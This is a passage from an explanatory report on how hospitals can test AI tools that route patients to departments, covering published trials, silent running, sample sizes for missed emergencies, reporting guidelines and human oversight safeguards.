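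An experiment before the trial is more relevant to routing software. The team trained a second version of PreA on 515 recorded consultations from rural clinics and community health centres, then tested both versions on 300 simulated patients. The second version failed to offer a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases and a needed test in 39%. Tao and colleagues conclude that it had learned the local doctors' habits, including the bad ones. A department classifier can learn a hospital's old booking mistakes in a similar way.

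### A language model at the reception desk

Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*, came closer to testing department routing, because many people at a reception desk want to know where to go. They first recorded 35,418 cases at ten reception desks in Wuhan and Shenzhen. About a third were "triaging" questions, such as which department to visit for a swollen foot.

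They used the recordings to build a chatbot and gave it facts about the hospital, for example that children under 14 normally go to paediatrics. With these facts, its answers to triage questions in a test on recorded questions scored 4.29 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.02 without them. The technology is now old, and the general model the researchers used for comparison was GPT-3.5. But a newer model would still need information about the particular hospital, such as where it sends a 13-year-old.

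The trial took place at a hospital in Shenzhen. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reports that the researchers randomised 2,185 people and analysed 2,164. Of those analysed, 1,084 put their questions to a nurse, while 1,080 spoke into a microphone and heard the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot seemed unsure, an alert called a nurse to check and correct the answer.

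The published accuracy figures for the alert imply that nurses had to step in about 36 times, or for one person in 30. The researchers later identified 40 answers that were uncertain or potentially harmful. The alert had caught 34 of these and missed six, and it had gone off twice without good reason. With so few cases, the share it would catch in the long run could be from 70% to 94%.

Wan and colleagues list phrases that suggest uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure". If the alert relies on such phrases, it will tend to miss wrong answers that are worded confidently, which patients are also more likely to believe.

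Evaluators scored the quality of the answers without knowing which group each came from. The table shows the average scores out of 5 and the patients' satisfaction.

| | Chatbot with nurse | Nurse alone |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, all questions | 3.91 | 3.39 |
| Empathy, all questions | 4.14 | 3.27 |
| Completeness, all questions | 4.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy, all questions | 4.18 | 4.23 |
| Accuracy, triaging questions | 4.18 | 4.22 |
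| Safety, triaging questions | 3.85 | 3.92 |

The chatbot's answers were kinder and more complete but no more accurate. People also had to repeat themselves less often (3.2% of cases compared with 14.4%) and showed negative emotion less often (2.4% compared with 7.8%). Some of the gain in completeness may be artificial, because when a nurse says "over there" and points, the answer is complete but looks incomplete in a transcript.

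Another concern in the review is that only 20 nurses took part, and the analysis does not seem to have allowed for this. One bad-tempered nurse can lower the scores of 50 people, so the 1,084 people provide less information than 1,084 independent observations would. The differences in satisfaction and empathy are so large that a better analysis would probably still find them.

The 828 triaging questions matter most for department routing, and the two groups scored almost the same on them. The chatbot's true average could be slightly better than the nurses' or up to about 0.2 points worse. This is probably the best randomised evidence that a supervised language model can advise patients on departments about as well as nurses do. But evaluators judged only the answers, and nobody checked where the patients went or whether the doctor there could help them.

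The comparison may also be slightly uneven. Triage questions made up 41% of the chatbot group's questions and 36% of the nurse group's, and the mix of questions differed by more than would be expected from chance. People may have asked the chatbot different questions than they would have asked a nurse.

An average safety score of 3.85 can also hide a dangerous answer. In one example, a parent says that a child with a cough has started to wheeze and suddenly has difficulty breathing. The nurse sends them straight to the emergency department and offers to tell the staff they are coming. The chatbot first directs them to paediatrics on the third floor, and only later mentions that breathing difficulty may need emergency treatment. The evaluators gave the nurse's answer 5 for safety and the chatbot's 1.

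The example probably comes from the test on recorded questions rather than the trial, because both answered the same question. Paediatrics is the right department for most children under 14, so the chatbot's first suggestion might have passed a simple test of department choice.

### Chatbots in the hands of the public

At home, patients have to describe the problem and interpret the advice themselves, without the nurse who could deal with a confused answer at the desk in Shenzhen. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this by randomly assigning 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

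Each participant read up to two of ten written scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. The trial therefore tested acuity triage, not the choice of department. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.

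The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares these results with what the models mentioned in conversations with participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition, talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

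The participants themselves did much worse. In each group that used a chatbot, fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The models named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69 when a participant described it. In at least 34 of those 69 cases, the participant's final answer included no relevant condition, even though the chatbot had named one.

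Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see why. In 16, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed to identify the condition. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of these. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the chatbot away from other explanations. The participants had every symptom in writing in front of them, whereas a real patient may not notice a symptom or may not realise that it matters.

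The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Such inconsistency is especially worrying in a routing tool, because a hospital that tested only the first description would think the tool was safe.

Participants also had trouble picking out the relevant suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

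Even a correct reply can be hard to act on. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots for patients, describes replies that mix self-care advice, emergency warnings and further questions, so that it isn't clear what to do first. The reply to the parent of the wheezing child had a similar fault.

In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the surgeon Gezzer Ortega calls the problem a communication gap rather than a knowledge gap. That fits the results for naming conditions, but fits those for urgency less well. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the wrong level of care about 44% of the time, compared with at least 56% for participants who used them. Perfect communication would therefore have removed only a small part of the urgency errors, and fixing the rest would have required a better model.

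All three models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at judging urgency and asking for missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether people using them will also do better. Simulated patients can't answer that question, because when the researchers replaced the participants with a language model, its results only weakly predicted those of the real participants.

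The participants were also not ill. Somebody with a real headache might describe it more carefully than a volunteer earning £2.25, but might also be too frightened or unwell to type much. Because participants imagined themselves as the patient, the trial did not test how well parents describe a sick child.

A routing tool that books one department avoids part of the problem, since the patient doesn't have to choose from a list of possible diagnoses. If the tool suggests three departments, the patient has to choose among them. In either case, the patient still has to describe their symptoms well enough for the tool to route them correctly.

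### What 45 patients can prove

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied department choice in a small group of real outpatients in *Assessing the utility of artificial intelligence throughout the triage outpatients*. They asked 45 patients to write down their age, sex and symptoms. Hospital staff and ChatGPT-3.5 then each suggested where the patients should go, and five doctors judged whether the suggestions matched. Three doctors found a match for all 45 patients, one for 43 and one for 42.

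This study has no randomised comparison, although its title calls it a randomised controlled study. Staff and ChatGPT assessed the same 45 patients, and the paper describes the work as a cohort study. The doctors also judged whether ChatGPT agreed with the staff, so a mistake that both made would count as a success.

Perfect agreement on 45 patients doesn't rule out occasional disagreement. If ChatGPT disagreed with the staff about 6% of patients overall, a sample of 45 would have about a one in 16 chance of containing no disagreements. The sample is even less informative about emergencies. If 2% of outpatients need emergency care, there is a 40% chance that a group of 45 contains none. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT-3.5 was not hopeless at choosing departments, but it was too small to show that the model was safe.

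### Trials without results

Two registered trials in Chinese outpatient clinics may add better evidence. One of them, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), involves 210 doctors at one hospital. About 140 see some patients who received a link to a chatbot before the visit and some who did not, while the other 70 see only patients without the link. The researchers can therefore check whether doctors treat all their patients differently once some arrive with a chatbot's advice. The PreA trial couldn't check this, because the same doctors saw the patients in all three groups.

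The hospital has about 1,200 patients a day, and the researchers registered a plan to run the experiment for two weeks from late May 2025. The registry listed no results as of June 2026. The main outcomes include visit length, tests, prescriptions and opinions of the visit. The researchers also plan to look at hospital admissions and follow-up visits, which could give some indication of harm. But patients get the link after booking an appointment, so the trial doesn't test department routing either.

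Chitla, Cui and Li (2026), in *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, registered a trial that compares usual care with two kinds of AI-written notes. Its main outcome is more useful because an expert will judge whether the doctor's final diagnosis was correct. The trial will also count referrals, which might reveal some patients who had come to the wrong clinic.

However, the trial was planned to include only about 150 visits, or 50 in each group. If the doctors in two groups had the same underlying accuracy of 80%, chance could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points between them. The trial was due to end in April 2026, and the registry listed no results in May. Either team may have published results elsewhere.

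### The missing trial

Among studies that measured whether real patients got the correct department, *Evolution of the “Internet Plus Health Care” Mode Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to a randomised trial, but it was not randomised, and Xinhua's program and nurses advised the same people. None of the trials described here measured missed emergencies in real patients as its main outcome.

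A trial could test whether a routing program sends fewer patients to the wrong department with about 550 patients in each group. If 8% of patients normally go to the wrong department and the program halves this, a trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The PreA trial had more patients than this in each group. Deciding afterwards which department was correct would be harder than recruiting enough patients, and ideally doctors who didn't know which patients had used the program would do it.

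A trial measuring missed emergencies would need far more people. Suppose 2% of patients have an emergency, and a program cuts the share of them given an ordinary appointment from 30% to 15%. Halving that share would change the outcome for only three in every 1,000 patients overall. A trial would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large Chinese hospital could recruit that many in a few weeks if it randomised everyone who opened its booking app, but following them up would take longer.

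Such a trial would also have to recruit people before they reach a clinic. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, criticise earlier studies of symptom-checking apps for recruiting from health care facilities, and recommend enrolling people in advance and recording what care they use when they fall ill. A trial that recruits in a waiting room can't include someone who is putting off care for chest pain because of an app's advice.

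## What should be shown before a routing system is used

No trial has yet shown how often routing software misses emergencies in real patients, so a hospital that wants to use it has to gather most of the evidence itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages for evaluating a model that helps doctors choose heart drugs. The stages begin with tests on old records, go on to silent running, in which staff record the model's suggestions but nobody acts on them, and end with a randomised trial and surveillance after launch. Choosing a drug is a very different decision from choosing a department, but much of the sequence suits routing too.

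| Step | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Define the use and the exclusions | Testing the tool on different people from those who will use it |
| Have clinicians label local complaints | Reference labels that repeat the hospital's own booking mistakes |
| Test on later records and at another hospital | A model that has learnt the habits of one place or period |
| Report results by department and patient group | Poor recall for infants or a small clinic behind a good average |
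| Check calibration | A threshold that lets too many emergencies through |
| Run silently on consecutive patients | Missing or garbled input, and missed emergencies in the real mix of patients |
| Launch in stages | Patients who misread or ignore the advice |

### Who the tool is for

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, recommends that researchers describe the target population, the intended users and the model's place in a patient's care. The guideline is meant for published papers, but a hospital needs the same description before it starts testing. This description should cover whether parents will use the tool for their children, which languages it accepts, which clinics it can book and what happens when it abstains.

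Any patient group excluded from the test must also be excluded from automatic routing once the tool is in use. If the hospital tests the tool without newborns, the tool must refer every newborn to a nurse.

The hospital should also write down its pass marks before seeing the model's results, including the highest rate of missed emergencies it will accept. Otherwise, staff may be tempted to decide that whatever the model achieved is good enough.

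### Labels from clinicians who have not seen the answer

The next step is to collect perhaps 1,000 complaints exactly as local patients typed them. Three clinicians read each complaint without seeing the model's suggestion, the department the patient booked or each other's answers. Each clinician lists every department that could properly assess the patient and says whether the patient needs emergency care.

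The hospital should keep the complaints on which the clinicians disagree, instead of dropping them as the outpatient referral benchmark apparently did. It could count a suggestion as correct if at least two of the three clinicians listed that department. It should also report the average number of departments counted as correct per complaint, because if that number were six out of 30, a program that guessed at random would be right 20% of the time.

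Using a majority vote to set the correct label is more dangerous when the label is urgency. If one of three clinicians thinks a boy's stomach ache could be testicular torsion, the vote discards her concern even though she may be right. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests that where experts often disagree, the reference standard can come from further tests or from what later happened to the patient. For a routing model, that means using the boy's eventual diagnosis. Some complaints will turn out to have contained no sign of the emergency, and it helps to count these cases separately because a model could not have caught them by reading the text better.

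### Later records, other hospitals and smaller groups

The developers should lock the model, which means they stop changing it, before they test it on records from after the training period and on records from another hospital. Hospitals divide their departments differently, so the comparison is fairer if it scores only the departments that both hospitals have. For a hospital that will use the tool only on its own patients, the test on its own later records matters more, while a supplier that wants to sell to many hospitals needs the test on another hospital's records.

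Collins and colleagues ask for results with confidence intervals for key groups of patients. For routing, the results include recall by department, age band, language and sex. A hospital can't examine every combination. With 30 departments, five age bands, two languages and two sexes, there are 600 combinations, so even 15,000 patients would average only 25 in each. It's better to choose a few groups in advance, starting with those in which a mistake would do the most harm.

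Results from small groups of patients can look reassuring without good reason. In *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), a team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children tested a model that reads ultrasound scans to predict which children with swollen kidneys will need surgery. The paper reports that the final version recognised 100% of the obstructed kidneys in girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but there were only six such scans. A model that misses more than a third of such cases could still get all six right. The 100% result for children with both kidneys swollen comes from a single scan. The researchers took results like these as support for the model's safety, but they provide almost no information about its accuracy in either group.

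Calibration matters most near the threshold for urgent referral, which may be as low as 2%. If the model gives 5,000 patients about a 2% probability of having an emergency, about 100 of them should have one. If 200 do, the predicted risk is half the actual risk, and many patients just below the threshold should have gone to emergency care. The gap between 2% and 4% is barely visible on a chart that runs from 0% to 100%, so the hospital should examine this range separately.

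### How many emergencies are enough

Suppose a model has a true miss rate m, meaning the share of emergencies that it sends to an ordinary clinic. The chance that it gets through n emergencies without missing any is

(1 − m)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − m) = −3.0, and for small m, ln(1 − m) is very close to −m. The upper limit is therefore about

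m = 3/n

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a hospital needs to test the model on about 300 emergencies without a miss. If 2% of patients have an emergency, collecting that many takes about 15,000 consecutive patients. The table gives the numbers for other targets and shows how many more emergencies are needed if the model misses one.

| Miss rate to rule out | Emergencies needed with no misses | Patients needed at 2% | Emergencies needed with one miss |
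|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 1,500 | 47 |
| 5% | 60 | 3,000 | 95 |
| 2% | 150 | 7,500 | 240 |
| 1% | 300 | 15,000 | 475 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good model can easily fail a test this small. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 emergencies without a miss. To give it an 80% chance of showing that its miss rate is below 1%, the hospital would need to test it on about 1,950 emergencies and allow up to 12 misses. If 2% of patients are emergencies, that means nearly 100,000 patients.

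The 300 emergencies also include different conditions. If 290 are heart attacks, strokes and fractures and ten are testicular torsions, a model that catches all 300 could still miss about a quarter of torsions in future patients.

### Why infants need their own calculation

A good result for all patients doesn't show that the model works well for infants. Suppose infants make up 5% of a hospital's patients and 4% of them need emergency care. A test on 15,000 patients would then include 750 infants, 30 of whom need emergency care. Even if the model missed none of the 300 emergencies in the test, its true miss rate for infants could still be as high as 10%.

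Lowering that limit to 1% would require 300 infant emergencies, which means a sample of 150,000 patients, including 7,500 infants. A hospital that routes 2,000 patients a day would reach 15,000 patients in about a week and 150,000 in two and a half months.

The hospital could also have a nurse route all infants instead of the model. It would see 100 infants a day, and at three minutes each, routing them would take five hours of a nurse's time. Many hospitals would probably prefer to pay for the nurse.

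### Enriched samples

The hospital can find 300 emergencies more quickly by searching its archive for emergency diagnoses, or by asking patients in the emergency department, if they are well enough, to write down what they would have typed at home. Researchers call a sample enriched if it contains a larger share of the cases they care about than ordinary practice does.

Some results from a sample enriched with emergencies do not describe ordinary practice. In a sample of 300 emergencies and 700 other patients, a model that catches 95% of emergencies and raises a false alarm for 5% of other patients would send 285 emergencies and 35 others to emergency care, so 89% of its alarms would be right. Among 10,000 ordinary patients with 200 emergencies, the same model would send 190 emergencies and 490 others, so only 28% of its alarms would be right. An emergency department that planned for the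 first figure would receive many more non-emergency patients than it expected.

The enriched sample also distorts calibration. If developers adjust the model's probabilities to fit it, a predicted 50% corresponds to only about 4.5% among ordinary patients, so they have to convert the probabilities back. Recall carries over to ordinary patients only if the emergencies in the sample resemble theirs. The sample won't include people too ill to type or those whose emergency nobody diagnosed.

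Testing on an enriched sample is a good way to reject a dangerous model early. The hospital still needs to test the model on consecutive patients to find out how many alarms to expect and whether it handles vague complaints well.

### Running the system silently

Running a model silently, on new patients but with its predictions hidden from the clinical team, can reveal failures that earlier testing missed. Kwong and colleagues' model for identifying obstructed kidneys had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of its original data. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.50. When the researchers ran the model silently between August and December 2020, its AUROC fell to 0.50 and it classified every kidney as obstructed.

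The model's poor performance on the new images came mainly from their file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, since the new ones were younger and more often had the right kidney affected, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. After retraining, the model reached an AUROC of 0.91 in another silent trial.

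A routing model could also fail because of errors in its input. A form might cut off complaints after 50 characters, speech recognition might drop the word "no" from "no chest pain", or the booking system might send a baby's age in months to a model that expects years. A test on clean text would miss these errors. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* adds that silent running can reveal delays and an unmanageable number of alerts.

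The run should include consecutive patients, because staff who choose whom to include will tend to pick those who are calm and articulate. It should also be long enough to cover different conditions. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model silently for six months, on 1,052 admissions, and checked its results month by month.

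During a silent run, the hospital can withhold the system's recommendation, but the questions patients answer may still influence where they book. A man who had planned to book gastroenterology may reconsider when asked whether the pain spreads to his left arm. The run will therefore give a slightly inaccurate picture of how patients would have booked without the tool. Red-flag rules should stay on throughout, because it would be indefensible to record "crushing chest pain" for research and tell the patient nothing.

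There is little agreement on how to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers run them, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says the review found huge variation and a lack of clear guidelines. According to the trade magazine mivision, a collaboration called Project CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

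### Finding the patients the model missed

A silent run reveals missed emergencies only if staff follow up the patients the model did not flag as urgent. Suppose 300 of 15,000 patients have an emergency, and the model flags 270 of them. If staff check only flagged patients, they will find only those 270 emergencies, and the model's recall will appear to be 100% when it is actually 90%. If staff also follow up the other patients but find only half of the 30 missed emergencies, recall will appear to be about 95%.

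The hospital should therefore search its records by computer for everybody in the run, looking for emergency visits, unplanned admissions, transfers, urgent operations and deaths. Checking only a random sample takes less work but gives a much less precise count. If there are 20 missed emergencies among 14,000 unflagged patients, a sample of 1,400 will contain about two. Multiplying the sample's count by ten gives the right total on average, but a count of two is compatible with anything from two to 72 missed emergencies in the whole group. Phone calls to find patients who went to another hospital can be limited to a sample.

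Admission is only a rough sign of a missed emergency. One patient may have come in for a planned operation, and another may have broken a leg the day after asking about a rash. Clinicians have to compare each admission with the original complaint, and they need a sensible time limit. A limit of 24 hours would miss some strokes that begin with dizziness, while a limit of three months would pick up many new illnesses. Under STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, researchers have to state the interval between the test and the reference standard, and any treatment in between.

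### Launching in stages

Silent running can't show how patients respond to the advice, so the hospital has to test this by giving the advice to patients, starting with a small number. They may book the suggested clinic, ignore the advice, or take the offer of an appointment as a sign that the problem can wait. At first, a nurse might have to approve each suggestion before the patient sees it. The tool could then advise a tenth of adult patients directly, and later everyone it is meant to serve.

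Each stage needs a stopping rule. Suppose the highest acceptable miss rate is 1%, and the hospital decides to pause if the tool misses four of the first 100 emergencies. A tool with a true miss rate of 1% would trigger this rule only about 2% of the time, while one with a true rate of 5% would trigger it 74% of the time. Pausing after two misses would stop the tool with the 5% rate more often, but it would also stop the acceptable one about a quarter of the time. Any death or lost organ should lead to a review, however few emergencies the tool has missed.

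Such rules take effect after a delay. If the tool advises 200 patients a day and follow-up lasts two weeks, another 2,800 patients will have used it before the hospital knows how the first day's patients fared. This is a good reason to keep the early stages small.

Developers may improve a system during early clinical use. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), which presents the DECIDE-AI guideline, argues that such changes are useful if developers make them safely and report them openly. But the changes also weaken the earlier evidence. If the hospital rewrites the prompt after a missed stroke, the 300 emergencies in its silent run tested a slightly different system. The hospital should at least rerun the stored complaints with the new prompt before carrying on.

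### What can go wrong after launch

"There is no such thing as a validated prediction model" argues that no model can be considered permanently validated. A model can pass every test and still be wrong months later because the hospital, the patients or the model itself has changed.

Changes to the department list are the easiest to handle. When a hospital merges two clinics, someone has to update the prompt or classifier the same day, or the tool will keep sending patients to a clinic that no longer exists. Seasonal illness is harder to handle because in a bad flu winter far more parents will type "fever and not eating", and a probability that was right in summer may be too low or too high. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier makes it easier to tell a normal winter from a fault.

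Suppliers also update language models, sometimes without the hospital asking. The contract should specify the model version and require notice of any change, so that staff can repeat the tests before it takes effect.

Staff can check some measures daily, such as the share of patients sent to each department, how often the model abstains and how often nurses overrule it. If dermatology's share doubles overnight, something has probably broken. Missed emergencies take longer to show up, and detecting them requires the same follow-up as before launch. Few hospitals seem to have described how they monitor their models. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI after deployment, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them.

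The least visible problem arises when a hospital retrains the model on visits that the model arranged. Suppose 70% of patients who typed "dizzy and unsteady" used to book neurology and 30% booked an ear, nose and throat (ENT) clinic. The model now sends all of them to the ENT clinic, where doctors refer 40% to neurology and keep the rest, some of them wrongly. The new records show 60% under ENT, although the patients' illnesses haven't changed. A model trained on these records will be more likely to choose ENT, and in a test on the same records, that choice will appear correct 60% of the time instead of 30%.

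Emergencies can produce a similar loop. If the program sends a boy with testicular torsion to hospital in time to save his testicle, a hospital that labels emergencies by bad outcomes would record him as a false alarm. Retraining on that record would make the model less likely to send the next boy with torsion to hospital.

To keep the tool's advice from distorting its later training data, the hospital should mark every visit that followed that advice and train on those visits only when clinicians have independently confirmed the department. It should also label emergencies by diagnosis instead of by whether the patient was harmed. Sending a small random share of patients to a nurse instead of the tool would provide labels that the tool hasn't influenced.

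### What the reporting guidelines require

Five guidelines cover most of the studies in this sequence. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to language models. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers diagnostic tests. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* presents CONSORT-AI, which covers randomised trials.

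| Guideline | Type of study | What it asks for that matters most in routing |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (27 items) | Building or testing a prediction model | Who judged the outcome and whether they were blinded, a reason for the sample size, results for key groups |
| TRIPOD-LLM (19 main items) | Work with large language models | Model version, prompts, number of labellers and how often they agreed, level of human oversight |
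| STARD-AI (18 new or modified items) | Diagnostic accuracy | Whether patients were consecutive, how researchers handled unclear results, a full table of results against the reference standard |
| DECIDE-AI (27 items) | Early use with real patients | Safety, how people use the system, and how their performance changes with practice |
| CONSORT-AI (14 new items) | Randomised trials | Algorithm version, handling of poor input, how the output affected decisions, analysis of errors |

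All five concern what researchers report, and none sets a minimum level of performance. A paper could satisfy every item while describing a model that misses half of all emergencies. Vasey and colleagues make a similar point in reply to experts who found DECIDE-AI too exhaustive. For example, researchers who did not study how users learn to use the system can meet that item by saying so and explaining why.

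Published triage studies provide much less evidence than should be required before a routing system is used. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* reviewed 14 studies of models for acuity triage. All used old records, and none reported putting a model into use or testing whether staff would accept it. Poor handling of missing data and failure to check calibration were common. Ashour and colleagues found the same weakness in calibration and too little testing at other hospitals.

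A model that nobody has checked for calibration is hardly ready for a decision that depends on a 2% threshold, even if its study was rated as having a low risk of bias. The review gave that rating to ten of its 14 studies.

Randomised trials of generative AI also leave out details that a hospital would need. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked 74 reports against CONSORT-AI. Only 23% fully reported the model's version, and only 36.5% fully reported the analysis of its errors. None of the 72 reports that should have explained how the researchers handled poor-quality input did so fully. For a routing tool, such input means the vague or misspelt complaints that many patients type.

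An earlier review, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, was much more favourable. The median trial among its 65 met 90% of the guideline. The results probably differ partly because Ko and colleagues split each item into several questions and counted it as reported only if a paper answered them all. Both reviews found that papers often omitted the algorithm's version.

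No review seems to have scored department-routing studies in this way, but better reporting would have answered some of the questions they leave open. STARD-AI requires a diagram of how participants moved through the study, which could have shown why Xinhua's researchers excluded more than half the people at the desk. A checklist helps only if researchers do the work it covers. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the rows for the intended sample size and for the analysis of errors and bias are blank.

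### Does all this testing cost more than it saves?

Patients continue to choose the wrong kind of care while a routing tool is being tested. Suppose a hospital routes 2,000 patients a day, and a tool would cut the share who book the wrong clinic from 8% to 4% and the share of emergencies given an ordinary appointment from 30% to 15%. Delaying the tool by three months would then mean 7,200 more wrong bookings and 540 more missed emergencies. Similarly, Wu and colleagues consider clinical trials necessary for the riskiest uses but too slow and expensive to run for every use.

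This is a serious objection to demanding perfection, because the fair comparison is with what patients do now. If patients on their own miss 30% of emergencies, a tool that misses 5% would be a great improvement, and withholding it until someone proved a rate below 1% would do harm.

But the objection depends on the tool being better, which the hospital doesn't yet know. The kidney model also looked excellent until the researchers ran it on new patients. If the routing tool halved wrong bookings but raised missed emergencies from 30% to 32%, the hospital would miss 72 more emergencies in three months. If each missed emergency counts as 100 wrong bookings, that increase would cancel the whole benefit. A silent run with 300 emergencies couldn't reliably detect such a small rise, although it would easily confirm a halving.

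An average can also improve while some patients do worse. A woman who would have called an ambulance for her chest pain might accept a cardiology appointment because a program offered her one. A silent run on people booking clinic appointments wouldn't include her, so the hospital should also test the model on the symptoms reported by patients who went straight to the emergency department.

The delay also need not last three months. At 2,000 patients a day, the hospital would have data on 15,000 patients in eight days and could finish two weeks of follow-up within the month. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials partly because they show how a model behaves in new conditions before anyone pays for a randomised trial. Meanwhile, with red-flag rules in place, nurses could use the tool's suggestions for low-risk choices, such as dermatology or allergy.

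A small hospital that books 100 patients a day would need five months to reach 15,000 patients. It could pool its results with those of other hospitals that use the same version of the model, because a missed stroke is an error at any hospital, even if their clinics have different names.

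## Human oversight and the law

Testing can show roughly how often a routing model is wrong, but the hospital must decide who will catch the remaining mistakes and how soon. In a hypothetical hospital that routes 10,000 patients a day, 200 need emergency care. Without human review, the model gives 40 of these 200 an ordinary appointment and books 600 other patients into the wrong clinic.

The table compares five safeguards, each used alone. It assumes that a nurse who spends three minutes on a case catches nine in ten of the missed emergencies she reviews, and that a doctor needs five minutes to redirect a patient.

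| Safeguard | Patients affected | Staff time a day | Missed emergencies caught, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-flag rules before the model | 150 more sent to emergency care | None at booking | 16 |
| Nurse confirms every case | 10,000 | 500 nurse hours | 36 |
| Nurse reviews uncertain cases only | 1,000 | 50 nurse hours | 22 |
| Patient can ask for a person | 300 | 15 nurse hours | 5 |
| Receiving department corrects mistakes | 500 | 42 doctor hours | 8 |

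If each nurse works seven hours, confirming every case takes 71 nurses a day. Combining the red-flag rules, the review of uncertain cases and a button for reaching a person takes less nursing time. Some emergencies would be caught by more than one of these, so suppose the rules catch 16, the review catches 12 more and the button another two. The combined plan then misses ten emergencies and takes 65 hours of nursing a day, while confirming every case misses four and takes 500 hours. The extra 435 hours catch six more emergencies, or about one for every 72 hours.

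### Red-flag rules

A red-flag rule runs before the model and overrides it. For example, if a patient currently has a tight or painful chest together with sweating, nausea, or pain in the arm or jaw, the rule might advise calling an ambulance and book no appointment. The same symptoms always produce the same advice, even after a supplier updates the language model, and staff can test every branch of the rule.

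Recognising the symptom is the hard part. A search for the words "chest pain" will also match "no chest pain" and "chest pain last year", but will miss patients who describe a heart attack in other words. Asking every patient a short tick-box question is more reliable, although people will skim a list of 30 symptoms and tick "none".

Rules catch only the emergencies that somebody thought to include, and they don't help a patient with eczema who is booked into the wrong clinic. They also raise false alarms. In the example, 134 of the 150 extra patients sent to emergency care didn't need it.

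Some rules should make the program ask a question instead of sending an ambulance. If a boy has stomach pain or vomiting, for instance, the program could always ask whether a testicle hurts or looks swollen. Most boys will answer no and can go on to an ordinary booking.

### Nurses, patients and receiving doctors

A nurse who confirms every case can catch both wrong clinic suggestions and missed emergencies. But if she sees only the typed complaint, she can't catch a problem that the patient left out. Hospitals also have a financial reason to hurry her. At 30 seconds a case, the work would take 12 nurses instead of 71. Slovenian triage nurses interviewed by Fekonja and colleagues described entering data wrongly and confusing one patient with another, and a rushed confirmation step could add such mistakes.

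Reviewing only uncertain cases makes better use of the nurse's time. It works well when a complaint could belong to two clinics, because the model will usually give them similar probabilities. But it misses any case in which the model gives the wrong clinic a high probability.

A right to reach a person lets patients get mistakes corrected when they notice them, such as a misinterpreted complaint. It also helps people who can't type or don't read the language well, but not patients who trust the wrong advice. The button for reaching a person should be on every screen, since a frightened patient may not finish the questionnaire.

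Requests for a person will also cluster at certain times of day. If a quarter of the 300 arrive between eight and nine in the morning, the hospital needs four nurses for that hour, even though the whole day's requests take only 15 hours of nurses' time. The right to ask for a person would be of little use to somebody having a stroke if the wait were long.

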